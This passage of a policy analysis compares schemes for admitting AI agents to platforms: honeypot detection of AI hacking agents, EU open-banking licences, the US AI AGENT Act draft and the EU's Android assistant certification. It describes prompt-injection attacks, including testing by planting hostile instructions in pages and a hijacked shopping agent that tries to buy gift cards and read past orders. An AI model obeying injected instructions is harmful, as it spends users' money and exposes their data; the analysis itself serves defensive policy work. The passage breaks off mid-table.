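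In 2024, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, used decoy servers to look for AI agents among hackers. The servers' output contained instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack script would ignore. The researchers also timed the replies to distinguish models from people, who type more slowly. They found a handful of likely AI agents among millions of attacks.

Passing such a challenge shows that the visitor can call a language model, but not that the model is working for a user. A scraper can pass by sending the puzzle to a model. If each answer cost a tenth of a cent, an operator copying 50,000 product pages a day, with a puzzle on every page, would pay $50 a day, which might deter a hobbyist but not a commercial rival. A person can also pass by pasting the puzzle into a chatbot, if the time limit allows. Like a definition that requires AI, the test would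 shut out the Friday grocery script and could let in a trojan that calls a model.

A test that relies on hidden instructions would also fail some agents because of how they are built. Kang and colleagues explain that some agents read a page's underlying code, which can include text that people never see, while others work from pictures of the page. An agent that works from pictures would miss the hidden instruction and fail the test. So would an agent trained by its provider to ignore instructions in web pages, which is a basic defence against prompt injection. A site that admitted agents based on this test would therefore favour those that are easier to hijack.

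## Registers and licences run by public authorities

Studying a visitor's behaviour doesn't show a website's operator which company is responsible for the visitor. A public authority can help by keeping a register of providers and making entry in it a condition of access. European banks have worked with such registers for years, and they have to serve the listed firms even if they don't want to.

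### Licences for open banking

Open banking lets a bank's customers use other companies' software with their accounts. The EU made this a right in its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which has applied since January 2018. Account-information firms read balances and transactions, for example to show all of a person's accounts together in a budgeting app. Payment-initiation firms start transfers from a customer's account, for example to pay a shop without a card. A bank may not require either kind of firm to sign a contract with it first.

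Banks had resisted these firms. In 2016 Germany's competition authority found that the banking industry's standard terms broke competition law by forbidding customers from entering their PINs and one-time codes into outside payment services. Amazon's Conditions of Use restrict Muse in much the same way. For banks, PSD2 settled the matter by legislation.

In return for access, the firms answer to a public authority. A payment-initiation firm needs a licence from its home country, at least €50,000 in starting capital, and insurance or a similar guarantee. An account-information firm only has to register and needs no minimum capital, but it does need the insurance or guarantee. Both submit a business plan, a security policy and evidence that their managers are fit, and the authority examines these before the firm may approach a bank. These requirements depend on the service, not the technology,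 so a company whose AI agent read its customers' bank accounts would presumably have to meet them too.

### How a bank recognises a licensed firm

A bank has to match each request to an entry in a register. Since September 2019, firms have identified themselves to banks with qualified certificates, which are electronic documents from issuers that EU governments supervise. The certificate gives the firm's name, its authorisation number, the authority that licensed it and the services it may provide.

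Suppose a budgeting app asks a bank for a customer's recent transactions:

1. The app's server presents its certificate when it connects to the bank.
2. The bank checks that the issuer is on an official list and that the certificate is in date and unrevoked.
3. It checks that the firm's licence covers the request. An account-information firm cannot start a payment.
4. The customer proves their identity to the bank, often in the bank's own app, and the bank releases the data.

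A Web Bot Auth signature proves control of an address that anyone can buy. The certificate is stronger evidence because its issuer has checked that an authority licensed the firm. The bank gets evidence of the customer's consent separately, from the customer.

If an authority withdraws a firm's licence, the firm's certificate keeps working until the issuer revokes it, so a careful bank also checks the register. When Britain left the EU single market at the end of 2020, many firms lost their EU status on the same day, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) called for their certificates to be revoked. A certificate also identifies a company, not a program, so it would look the same if an attacker had taken over the firm's software.

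### Logging in as the customer

Before PSD2, many firms asked customers for their online banking logins and logged in as the customer. The bank could not tell the firm from the customer, as Amazon cannot with Comet, so it could not limit the firm's visits or distinguish them from a thief's. Customers also got used to typing their bank passwords into other companies' pages, a habit that phishing relies on.

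PSD2 requires a firm to identify itself to the bank every time it accesses a customer's account. In 2017 the EBA wanted to stop firms from getting in through the customer's web page, but the European Commission kept that page as a fallback for when a bank's dedicated interface fails. A firm that uses the fallback must still identify itself, so software may operate the customer's page, but not under the customer's identity.

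### Refusals, fraud and cost

A bank may refuse access to a licensed firm only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. It must tell the customer and report the refusal to its regulator. Banks rarely needed to refuse outright, since they could make the process tedious. In 2020 the EBA published a list of such obstacles. Some banks made customers type their account numbers or prove their identity more often than necessary, and some required licensed firms to register with the bank as well.

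Overall fraud totals provide little evidence of how well the register keeps impostors out. The Commission's 2023 review of PSD2 credited the directive with reducing fraud, mainly because it requires customers to prove their identity in two ways for most electronic payments. That rule applies whether or not an outside firm is involved. Most of the remaining fraud involves cards, or transfers that criminals make themselves or trick customers into making, and criminals don't need a certificate for any of these.

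PSD2 also requires the bank to refund the customer first when an outside firm is involved in an unauthorised payment. The bank then recovers the money from the firm if the firm was at fault. The firm has to prove that its own part of the process worked.

The Commission's review put the banks' one-off cost of building the interfaces at about €2.2 billion. Banks cannot charge licensed firms for the access that PSD2 requires, so they pay for interfaces that competing software uses.

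In June 2023 the Commission proposed replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a regulation. The proposal would list forbidden obstacles to access and require banks to give customers a dashboard where they can see each firm's permission and withdraw it without the firm's cooperation. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025, but PSD2 continues to govern access until the new rules apply.

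### The American rule

The United States has a similar statutory right but no rule that regulators can enforce. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 entitles consumers to their own financial records, and the Act's definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual".

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that would have let outside firms collect these records without a licence. A firm would have had to tell the customer what data it wanted, promise to limit its use of the data and obtain signed consent, which would have lasted at most a year. A bank could have refused a firm that gave no evidence of adequate data security, but it could not have charged for access.

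Banks sued the same day. In 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, decided to rewrite the rule, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped it from enforcing the old one in the meantime. The CFPB asked the public whether a "representative" could be any company the customer chose or had to be a fiduciary, someone legally required to put the customer's interests first. Requiring a fiduciary could exclude AI agent providers that have only the user's consent.

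The CFPB's new open-banking proposal was close to release in August 2026, when the Trump administration was reviewing it (Berry, 2026, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*). *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the CFPB was moving to lift the ban on charging for access. Whether banks or financial technology firms sue will probably depend on the details of the fees, according to experts cited in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026). The fees matter because a bank that can set any price can shut out a rival's software without refusing it access.

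### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wants to extend a right of this kind to shopping sites, social networks and other large platforms. He released the AI AGENT Act as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. When he introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, he cited a newly disclosed hack in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

The introduced bill seems to follow the draft closely. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same right to appoint an agent, registration scheme and duties to the user, and the U.S. Senate's record of the bill lists the same related statutes. Davis Wright Tremaine also says the federal standards work might draw on the Internet Engineering Task Force and two similar groups, which the draft does not name. The wording and figures below come from the June draft.

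The U.S. Senate draft would let a user of a covered platform appoint one or more "custodial user agents" to manage their purchases, posts and account settings. It defines such an agent as "a software-based agent that is expressly authorized by a user" to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf. The agent must do this "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner".

The definition does not depend on AI, so even a script that orders groceries every Friday could qualify. An agent that simply holds the user's password probably would not, since nothing limits what it may do. The draft does not explain "transparent", but an agent that passes itself off as an ordinary browser would be hard to describe that way.

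The right covers only platforms that had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in at least one month of the past year. The draft does not define "customer", but it names social media among the services it covers, so the term presumably includes people who use a free site. Shops below the threshold could go on refusing agents.

### Registration by self-attestation

A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency, before its agent used a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, declaring for themselves that they meet the terms. The FTC or a certifier it recognises would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

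The draft makes access conditional on registration, not on the evaluation. Read literally, it would let a provider attest on 1 March and send its agent into customers' accounts the next day, although the FTC might not finish evaluating the registration until late August. FTC rules could close this gap by withholding registration until the evaluation is complete, but a new company could then wait six months to serve its first customer on a covered platform. An EU payment firm also has to wait, but its authority has three months to decide on a complete application.

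Warner's office describes the result as a "registry of trusted, secure AI agents" in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), but the draft registers providers, each of which could run many agents. Unlike PSD2, the draft doesn't specify which documents a provider must submit. Attesting falsely to a federal agency can be a crime, which gives prosecutors a simple charge if they can find the person who did it.

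The FTC could also recognise independent certifiers, which would publish their own standards and assess agents periodically. An agent certified in good standing would be rebuttably presumed to comply with its duties to users. Anyone alleging a violation would have to rebut that presumption with evidence, most of which the provider would hold.

To be independent, a certifier could not belong to a provider or platform, or earn most of its revenue from a single one. Two providers could still each supply 45% of its revenue, which would give it a reason not to fail either. A limit on the combined share from the largest clients would work better.

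### Duties to the user

Once registered, an agent would owe its user duties that neither a contract nor the user's consent could remove. It would have to:

- protect the user's data, use it only for the service the user asked for, and never use it for advertising or profiling;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense or causing harm that it could reasonably foresee;
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
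- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission.

The last duty would apply to a shopping agent that uses a second agent to find discounts. If the user had allowed only the shopping agent to buy, it could not let the second agent make the purchase.

Warner's office calls these obligations "fiduciary-like" in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*. The provider could charge a subscription or show adverts that don't depend on tracking the user. It could also earn commission from shops, provided it did not put its own interests ahead of the user's.

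The draft places the duties on the agent, although software can't pay a fine. It requires the provider to take reasonable measures to make the agent comply, and holds the provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. But another clause requires the FTC to make rules for removing a provider whose agent "has violated" the duties, which could allow removal after a single violation. Senator Mark Warner's office reads the clause as applying to repeat violations. The text should make this explicit, because a provider with a million users can hardly avoid an occasional mistake.

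Fines could be large, because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum penalty for breaking an FTC rule exceeds $50,000 per violation, so a fault affecting 1,000 people could in theory cost a provider more than $50 million. Such fines would deter companies like Google or Perplexity much more than criminals using shell companies.

### Refusals and appeals

A platform could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered, if it "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", if its user had withdrawn consent, or if it did not meet the platform's own privacy and security standards. Those standards would have to follow industry best practice and go no further than reasonably necessary to address a threat. The platform would have to file them with the FTC for publication.

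A platform that refused an agent under its security standards would have to report its reasons to the FTC and notify the provider. The provider would have 14 days to fix the problem (a provisional figure, bracketed in the draft), and the platform could keep the agent locked out during that time. The provider could then appeal to the FTC, which could grant access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform had submitted.

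This appeal would favour platforms. The FTC would judge the refusal largely on the platform's own account of it, and the draft sets no deadline for a decision. A startup that relied on one large shop for most of its business could run out of money while it waited. But the reports would be public, so a platform that repeatedly refused its competitors on weak grounds would leave evidence of it.

Platforms could also set reasonable limits on the number and type of requests, and charge for use above them. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. The price of access would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing it, and a provider could ask the FTC to review it. A platform could not change its interface to shut agents out, and if it ran its own agent, it would have to offer competing agents an equivalent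 interface.

### People who run their own agents

Under the draft, a user who runs an agent only for themselves counts as a provider. This protects people who don't want to give a company access to their accounts, and lets a hobbyist's agent enter on the same terms as Google's.

It also appears to require the hobbyist with the Friday grocery script to register with the FTC and make the same kind of attestation as a large company. The duties of loyalty and record-keeping would apply to software that served its own author. If one in a thousand customers of a platform with 50 million customers registered such a script, the FTC would receive 50,000 registrations. It would have to evaluate about 278 a day, including weekends, to finish within 180 days.

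This provision would not cover a woman who ran the same script for her elderly father, because she would be acting for another user. The draft might then treat her as an ordinary provider, if a private person counts as an "entity". A better rule would exempt people who run an agent for themselves or their household from registering, and let the platform rely on the account holder's sign-in and tight limits on volume. The exemption would tempt scrapers to pose as thousands of hobbyists, but each fake hobbyist would need an account on the platform.

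### Impostors, scrapers, malware and hijacked agents

A platform that could check the register securely would catch an impostor using a registered provider's name. The draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, 180 days to choose or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration. Platforms would have to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, so they might design the interfaces before the standards existed. An impostor could also register under its own name and make false attestations. Android's accessibility label, which developers also gave themselves, deterred few criminals where nobody checked it.

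Senator Mark Warner's office says that registration would keep out "malicious apps masquerading as user-empowering software", citing the quiz app in the Cambridge Analytica affair. Registration probably would not have kept that app out, because a real academic offered it and could have registered. The duties would have helped more, because they forbid secondary commercial use of any data linked to "a specific person", which would include data about the quiz-takers' friends.

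A scraper could exploit the same definition, because most shop prices are not linked to a person. A registered provider could pay people to appoint its agent, send the agent through a shop's catalogue and sell the prices to a rival without breaking the rule on data. The shop would have to rely on its request limits and fees. A duty to collect only the information the errand requires, personal or not, would close this gap.

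Malware on a user's phone or computer would not need the interface for registered agents, since it can already act inside a signed-in account. It would be easier to stop if platforms blocked all automation outside that interface, but they would still have to recognise the malware as automation.

A hijacked agent would pass every check at the interface. The record of its actions would help the user show what happened, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft bill doesn't allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent acts without authority. The firm gives the example of an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" that picks one much more expensive than the user expected. The bill leaves the problem to a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse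 and honest mistakes.

### A separate entrance

The bill provides for agents to enter through their own interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control the user's browser and deal with the platform as the user, as Comet does. The table compares the bill with the European rules for banks.

| | EU open banking | AI AGENT Act (June draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Check before access | An authority examines the firm's papers | Registration, possibly by self-attestation; evaluation within 180 days |
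| How the platform recognises the provider | A qualified certificate | Standards still to come |
| Software that enters as the customer | Must identify itself every time | Not addressed |
| Charge for access | None for the access the law requires | Reasonable fees above a usage limit |
| Unauthorised transaction | The bank refunds the customer, then recovers from a firm at fault | No rule on who bears the loss |

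Perplexity could register to use Amazon's interface and accept the duties, the request limits and possibly fees. It could also decline and keep Comet in the user's browser, where the Ninth Circuit's August ruling currently favours it. The separate interface is most useful to providers whose agents are blocked by platforms, and offers little to those whose agents already have access through the browser.

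Amazon might argue that the bill helps it block Comet, because a platform may deny access to an unregistered custodial user agent. But an agent that hides what it is may not be "transparent", in which case it would not be a custodial user agent, and the bill would neither protect nor forbid it. Congress could follow the EU and require agents in the user's browser to identify themselves too. Providers would then have less reason to avoid registration, but a platform with no duty to admit their agents could use that identification to turn them away, so the rule would have to come with a right of access.

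### Objections

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, supports the aim of giving people agents that can stand up to platforms but doubts that the technology is ready. She argues that nobody can yet produce reliable records of what an agent did and why, or trace a bad result to the agent responsible when several work together. The draft requires records only of an agent's actions, not of its reasons. Logging clicks and purchases is feasible today, though a log would not always show why an agent chose the wrong shop. Goodman also thinks that a premature law can push the technology forward if the government has the capacity to make that happen.

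She raises a harder problem about loyalty, which is that an agent has to infer much of how its user weighs price against quality, status and ethics. If an agent buys a more expensive brand of coffee that pays the agent's provider a commission, it may have inferred that its user cares about how farmers are paid, or the provider may have biased the choice. An action log would look the same in both cases, and Warner's office would allow the commission. An investigator could compare what the agent buys across many users with and without commissions, but a single user could not.

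Goodman's political objection is that the bill's registration requirement may assume an independence that the FTC no longer has. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. An agency under political direction could be slow to register companies that the White House dislikes, or quick to remove them. Fixed deadlines, a right to go to court, and certifiers whose approval was enough for registration would limit this.

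She also doubts that mandatory interfaces will be easy to enforce, given the EU's difficulties in making Apple and Meta open theirs, but she notes that the US has imposed them before, on telephone networks. In its *Carterfone* decision of 1968, the Federal Communications Commission required telephone companies to let customers attach their own devices to the network. In the 1970s the agency set up a register of approved equipment, because the telephone companies had insisted on protective hardware between their lines and other firms' phones. However, a test at registration is much less informative for an AI agent than for a telephone, which does the same thing every day.

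Davis Wright Tremaine is more concerned with security, since an interface that a platform has to open also gives attackers another way in. The firm expects sellers to write pages aimed at persuading agents, and thinks it will be hard to separate legitimate persuasion from interference. It also expects the duties to put pressure on providers that rely on targeted advertising, and that effect is probably intended.

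### The ACCESS Act and the bill's prospects

Warner's ACCESS Act, first proposed in 2019, would have required large social networks to let users move their data to competitors and let them appoint a trusted third party to manage their privacy and account settings. The 2025 version applied to platforms with more than 100 million monthly users in the United States and required the third-party agents to register, according to PolicyRisk's *ACCESS Act of 2025*. The AI AGENT Act halves the threshold and extends the idea from social media to shopping, personal finance and AI services.

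Congress never passed the ACCESS Act, despite support from both parties. Warner introduced the 2025 version with the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, according to LegisTrack's *ACCESS Act of 2025*. The AI AGENT Act had no other sponsor when it went to the Senate's commerce committee in July. A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Warner in the Senate, Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. S. 5051 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses have passed it.

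## Certification of AI assistants on Android under EU law

A binding EU decision already lets a platform require AI assistants to be certified. The decision rests on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for a few very large platforms, called gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the operating-system features that its own services use, but allows it to take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the system's integrity.

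About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, many of the features that an AI assistant needs were almost exclusively available to Gemini. The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what EU law requires for AI on Android, and adopted its decision on 16 July. The decision binds Google but does not find that it broke the law, so it carries no fine (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

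### Eleven features

Google has to open 11 features to rival AI services and may demand a certificate for five of them.

| Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Certificate allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Start when the user holds the button | No |
| Always-on hotword detection | Start when the user says its wake word, even with the screen off | No |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and share with assistants | Yes |
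| Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen and sensors to offer suggestions unprompted | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Call actions that an app offers, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Screen automation | Tap through another app in a background window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
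| System-level on-device models | Use AI models already on the phone, on equal terms with Google's services | No |
| On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models | No |
| Background execution | Keep working when the user is not looking at it | No |

In Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), Alba Ribera Martínez, who writes about competition law, counts 12 features. She lists access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Maps, as a separate feature, while the Commission includes it in structured on-device integration.

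The two ways of acting in other apps give the app's developer different amounts of control. Structured integration works only for tasks the developer has chosen to offer. Screen automation imitates a person using the app, as Gemini does when it fills a grocery cart, and the Commission mentions only the user's consent when describing it. The decision binds Google but not shops, so a shop could still refuse a certified assistant.

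### What an assistant has to show

An assistant that passes certification becomes a "Qualified AI assistant". Google writes the detailed terms, which must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory. The published measures list what the terms may cover, and Ribera Martínez quotes the main criteria.

An assistant needs "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what a user wants and act on it autonomously. An outsider could test this by giving the assistant 200 requests, such as "order the usual from the pizza place", and counting how many it completes. But "advanced" doesn't define a pass mark, so Google has to set one in its terms, and any fixed number will soon look low as models improve.

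This criterion presumably exists to reserve the route for AI assistants, but it doesn't identify the honest ones. A trojan's maker could meet it by calling a commercial model, as the PromptSpy trojan already does, and so could a scraper's operator or a small honest developer. An app that only helps people with poor eyesight reorder prescriptions, using a small model on the phone, might not count as advanced, even though it would be less dangerous than a general assistant.

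The assistant must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", such as prompt injection. An outside tester could measure resistance to prompt injection by planting hostile instructions in 300 pages and messages and counting how often the assistant follows them.

An assistant that obeyed none of the 300 instructions could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, if its users together encountered 1,000 pages with such instructions a day, it might obey ten of them. Real attackers will also write new instructions when the old ones stop working.

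The tester would need an agreed set of attacks and an agreed pass mark. Google's own security staff doubt that the standards are ready. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026) notes that the European standards body ETSI released its baseline security standard for AI only in December 2025, and that the standard does not yet address the risks specific to agents. Until a standard covers those risks, Google's terms will define "adequately". Google also has to choose between publishing the test pages, which developers could then train their assistants on, and keeping them secret, which would leave a rejected developer unable to check the score.

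A hardening requirement would not keep out dishonest providers. A criminal has reason to make a trojan resist everyone else's instructions, so the trojan could pass, and so could a scraper. A small developer would get some resistance from the model it rents but might struggle to pay for thorough testing.

The remaining criterion requires the developer to show that it "remains abreast of emerging AI-based vulnerabilities" and has policies and processes for assessing how resilient its assistant is. An outsider can check whether the documents exist and how fast the company fixed flaws that others reported, but cannot easily tell whether its staff keep up with new vulnerabilities.

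A shell company could write such policies in an afternoon, though applying would at least require it to deal with a certifier, which many criminals would rather avoid. An established company whose business is scraping data would have genuine policies. A lone developer who reads every security bulletin but has written nothing down could fail. This criterion therefore favors large companies over small ones and does little to exclude scrapers.

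A scraper's operator might well seek certification by offering a working shopping assistant that also copies the prices from every shop app it opens, including prices the shop never puts on its website. Google may set privacy standards, but these would not cover prices, and neither does the AI AGENT Act's data rule. None of the criteria that Ribera Martínez quotes limits an assistant to the task the user gave it.

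### Certifiers, deadlines and appeals

Both Google and independent organisations, called trusted certification authorities in the measures, will assess and certify assistants. Each assessment must finish within four weeks of the application, and Google may not add commercial requirements, such as a share of the assistant's revenue. The features must be free, but the Commission's summary does not specify who pays an outside certifier.

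Google has four deadlines:

- By 1 February 2027, it must publish draft terms, on which other companies and the Commission can comment.
- By 1 May 2027, it must publish the final terms and start accepting applications.
- By 1 August 2027, it must open the features, in Android 18.
- By 1 August 2028, it must let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time, in Android 19.

A developer that applies on the first possible day should therefore have an answer by 29 May, about two months before the deadline for opening the features. Four weeks is short for a first assessment but could be long for an update, because companies often change the models behind their assistants. If Google's terms required a new assessment for every significant change, a rival that updated its assistant monthly could spend up to 48 weeks a year waiting. The terms will have to specify which changes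 need a new assessment.

Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can seriously and immediately harm users. Ribera Martínez objects that the measures do not specify how strong the evidence must be. She compares this power to Google's Play Protect scanner, which has sometimes flagged harmless apps. On her reading, Google also appoints the body that hears appeals against certification decisions.

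Software that does not use AI can become a "Qualified Service" through a separate route, so developers do not have to add a model just to qualify. The Friday grocery script and automation apps like Tasker would presumably use this route. But the Commission's summary gives no criteria or time limit for it, so the developer of a simple tool knows much less about its chances of qualifying than OpenAI does.

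### Google's security case

On the day of the decision, Google complained in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that phone makers already vet assistants and that the decision removed this safeguard. Such vetting can be limited, as when ByteDance's Doubao assistant got deep access to a Chinese phone through a business deal with the manufacturer.

Kleidermacher and Liderman made a more detailed case in an August post, which 12 outside experts signed. Their warnings deserve an answer, even though several of the signatories work for companies, including DEKRA, SGS and TrustCB, that sell security testing or certification and could gain business from stricter vetting.

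Google cannot require a certificate for access to ambient data. Kleidermacher and Liderman warn that this would give any unvetted app continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen. The Commission replies that other services will get this data under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google's own services. Those conditions protect users who understand what they are agreeing to, but malware's long use of the accessibility interface shows that users often don't.

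The line between the features also looks odd, because context-aware intelligence and ambient data both include what is on the screen, but Google may require a certificate only for context-aware intelligence. An app that failed certification might therefore still monitor the screen, though it could not tap through other apps or access their stored data.

Kleidermacher and Liderman also say that the decision obliges Google to let users skip certification and grant any app even screen automation. A fraudster posing as the victim's bank could talk the victim through the steps. But without the bypass, people could not use the protected features on their own phones with software that Google or an approved certifier had not assessed, including assistants they had built themselves.

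A one-day delay before the bypass granted the permission would barely inconvenience a hobbyist, but it would give the victim of a phone scam time to hang up and ask someone. But the Commission says that Google's solutions must not involve unnecessarily cumbersome settings or extra friction for users. If that applies to the bypass, Google may have to defend even a sensible delay as necessary.

Apple (2026) raised similar objections to the April draft, including that assistants listening for a wake word could record people by accident. Apple has an interest too, because the Commission could ask the same of the iPhone. John Gruber expects it to do so in *European Commission* (Daring Fireball, 2026), and calls the Android measures "breathtaking in scope". He overstates them when he writes that Google may not oversee other companies' assistants at all, since it may set conditions for five features.

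As Gruber reads the measures, a third-party app would have to share its data with every assistant on the phone or with none. The workplace chat app Slack, for example, could not share with Gemini alone. If it shared, Slack would depend on the certifier and the user to keep a careless assistant away from its customers' messages, so weak certification would also hurt companies that never agreed to rely on it.

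Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, told reporters that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of their data, according to *Consumers need not fear Google's DMA privacy claims, EU's Ribera says* (Hirst, 2026). Certification cannot guarantee that. The Commission is more careful in its written reasons, which say that privacy and cybersecurity law continue to apply and that users will decide which assistants to install and what each may access. Those laws will probably restrain companies with something to lose but have little effect on criminals.

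### A rival as examiner

Google engineers Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that under the measures an outside authority could admit an app "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers", and they want Google to keep the final say over approval, suspension and revocation. Ribera Martínez, by contrast, reads the measures as letting Google approve the authorities and revoke certificates.

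Both descriptions could be partly right if Google chooses the authorities but does not review each certificate they issue. But the description by Google's engineers seems too strong, because Google's power to suspend a certified assistant is a form of oversight. Their alternative would let Google alone make the final decision on its competitors.

Google has a conflict of interest because every assistant it refuses competes with Gemini. The certificate also covers the features that matter most to a rival, which let an assistant understand the user's situation and act on it. Google might refuse an assistant because it is dangerous or because it is a strong competitor. A rejected company would find it hard to show which, particularly where the criterion depends on a vague word like "adequately".

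Ribera Martínez argues that the Commission has contradicted itself. In March 2025 it decided how Apple must open iPhone features to other companies' connected devices, such as smartwatches. The Commission stated in that decision that a gatekeeper cannot have discretion over which companies benefit from Article 6(7). It also rejected the argument that others "cannot be trusted" merely because they are not the gatekeeper, since trust is a subjective judgement that nobody else can verify. Yet she argues that most of the Android criteria concern trust in some way.

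The Apple decision also distinguished integrity, which Article 6(7) mentions, from security and privacy, which it does not. According to the decision, legislators had considered and rejected security and privacy as justifications. The Commission now lets Google require assistants to meet "privacy, security and integrity standards", which is hard to reconcile with the Apple decision.

The April draft was closer to the Apple decision. It would have given all apps equal access to the features, without more cumbersome settings, according to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*. Ribera Martínez thinks the most likely explanation for the change is that the Commission came to see agents as posing a different kind of risk from connected devices.

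AI assistants arguably pose greater risks than smartwatches. A badly made smartwatch might leak the notifications it displays, while an assistant with screen automation could operate a banking app, and a malicious web page could hijack it. An agent's integrity is also harder to separate from its security than a watch's, because hijacked software can change the phone's settings. If so, the Commission was right to allow certification and should explain why its earlier reasoning does not apply.

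By contrast, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, criticises the decision as too strict on Google. In ICLE's *EU's Android AI Mandate Could Leave Europeans With Less Choice* (2026), its competition director Dirk Auer says that the Commission wants "objective and verifiable evidence" of harm before Google may restrict access, a condition that does not appear in Article 6(7). But Article 6(7) does require the gatekeeper to justify its measures and show that they are strictly necessary, which would be difficult without evidence. Auer's objection would matter most for new kinds of attack, where there would be no proof of harm until people had been harmed.

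Defenders of certification can point out that Google must act within four weeks and treat applicants alike, and that its terms go out for comment before they take effect. Applicants can also go to an independent certifier. How much this helps depends on Google's role in approving certifiers, because a certifier that Google can drop has a reason not to be generous to Google's rivals. The AI AGENT Act would avoid this problem by having the Federal Trade Commission recognise certifiers.

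Ribera Martínez's complaint about transparency is harder to answer. The draft would have required Google to supply public versions of all its compliance reports, including monthly ones. The final measures guarantee a public version only of the report on each finished feature, and Google prepares the others only when the Commission asks. Competitors will therefore see less of Google's work while it builds the features, and the Commission will have to find more problems itself. The final text also refers less often to APIs (documented interfaces that outsiders can call and test) and more often to results, which makes it harder for a competitor to show that its assistant gets worse access than Gemini.

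The EU could instead make deep access depend on certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, its security law for digital products. This would remove Google's conflict of interest by replacing its judgement with a public standard. But a general security certificate would show little about an assistant's resistance to prompt injection until someone wrote a test for it.

Google's terms could reduce the conflict of interest more simply by having an independent certifier run the same tests on Gemini and publish both scores. If Gemini obeyed hostile instructions on 4 of 300 test pages, Google would find it hard to justify rejecting a rival that obeyed them on 3. The published criteria would also be easier to measure, because "adequately hardened" would at least mean as hardened as Gemini.

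### Whether anyone will apply

John Gruber predicts on Daring Fireball that Google will most likely build all of this and that no major assistant will use it, because the access is limited to Android in the EU. He cites the iPhone as a precedent. Apple had to let other companies use their own browser engines on iPhones in Europe, and none has done so. He also thinks Google might instead withdraw Gemini's deep integration from Europe, though he is not sure the decision permits that.

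The comparison with browsers is imperfect because a browser engine is a huge piece of software that a company would have to adapt and maintain for one region. ChatGPT and Claude already run on Android, and connecting an existing app to new features should take less work. Certification adds to the cost, however, and a small developer may decide that one market is not worth a few weeks of paperwork.

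Google's critics think the stakes are high enough for companies to seek certification. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, argues that because most people carry one phone, whoever controls its operating system controls which AI services can compete. It adds that assistants improve with use, as search engines do, so an early lead could be hard to reverse. Auer replies that ChatGPT has about 70% of chatbot use in the EU and Google is the challenger. But chatting requires only an ordinary app, and ChatGPT's lead there does not give it the Google-controlled access it needs to order groceries through other apps.

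On 28 September, Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the decision (Case T-639/26), according to Digital Policy Alert. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports Google's claim that the Commission's orders would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks.

In July the Commission published the 32 pages of measures but not the full decision containing its reasons, which it has promised to make public. Those reasons will show whether and how it distinguishes agents from smartwatches. A challenge at the General Court does not automatically suspend a decision, so the 1 February 2027 deadline for Google's draft terms stands unless the judges order otherwise.

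## Withdrawing access from agents that go wrong

A certificate records how an assistant performed when an assessor tested it. The same assistant may later read a hostile web page, or get around an obstacle in a way its user never wanted. It is still a genuine product from a known provider, so a platform that checks agents only when they arrive will probably not notice the change.

### One hijacked agent, test by test

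The agent in the shoe example has a mandate, signed by its user, for one pair of a particular shoe, from either of two shops, for at most $99.99. While comparing prices, it opens a page containing a prompt injection, and the injection works. The agent now tries to buy gift cards from one of the shops and to read the user's past orders. The table shows what that shop would find if it reran the earlier tests at that moment.

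| Test | What the shop finds | Does the agent still pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition | Software that a user has expressly authorised | Yes |
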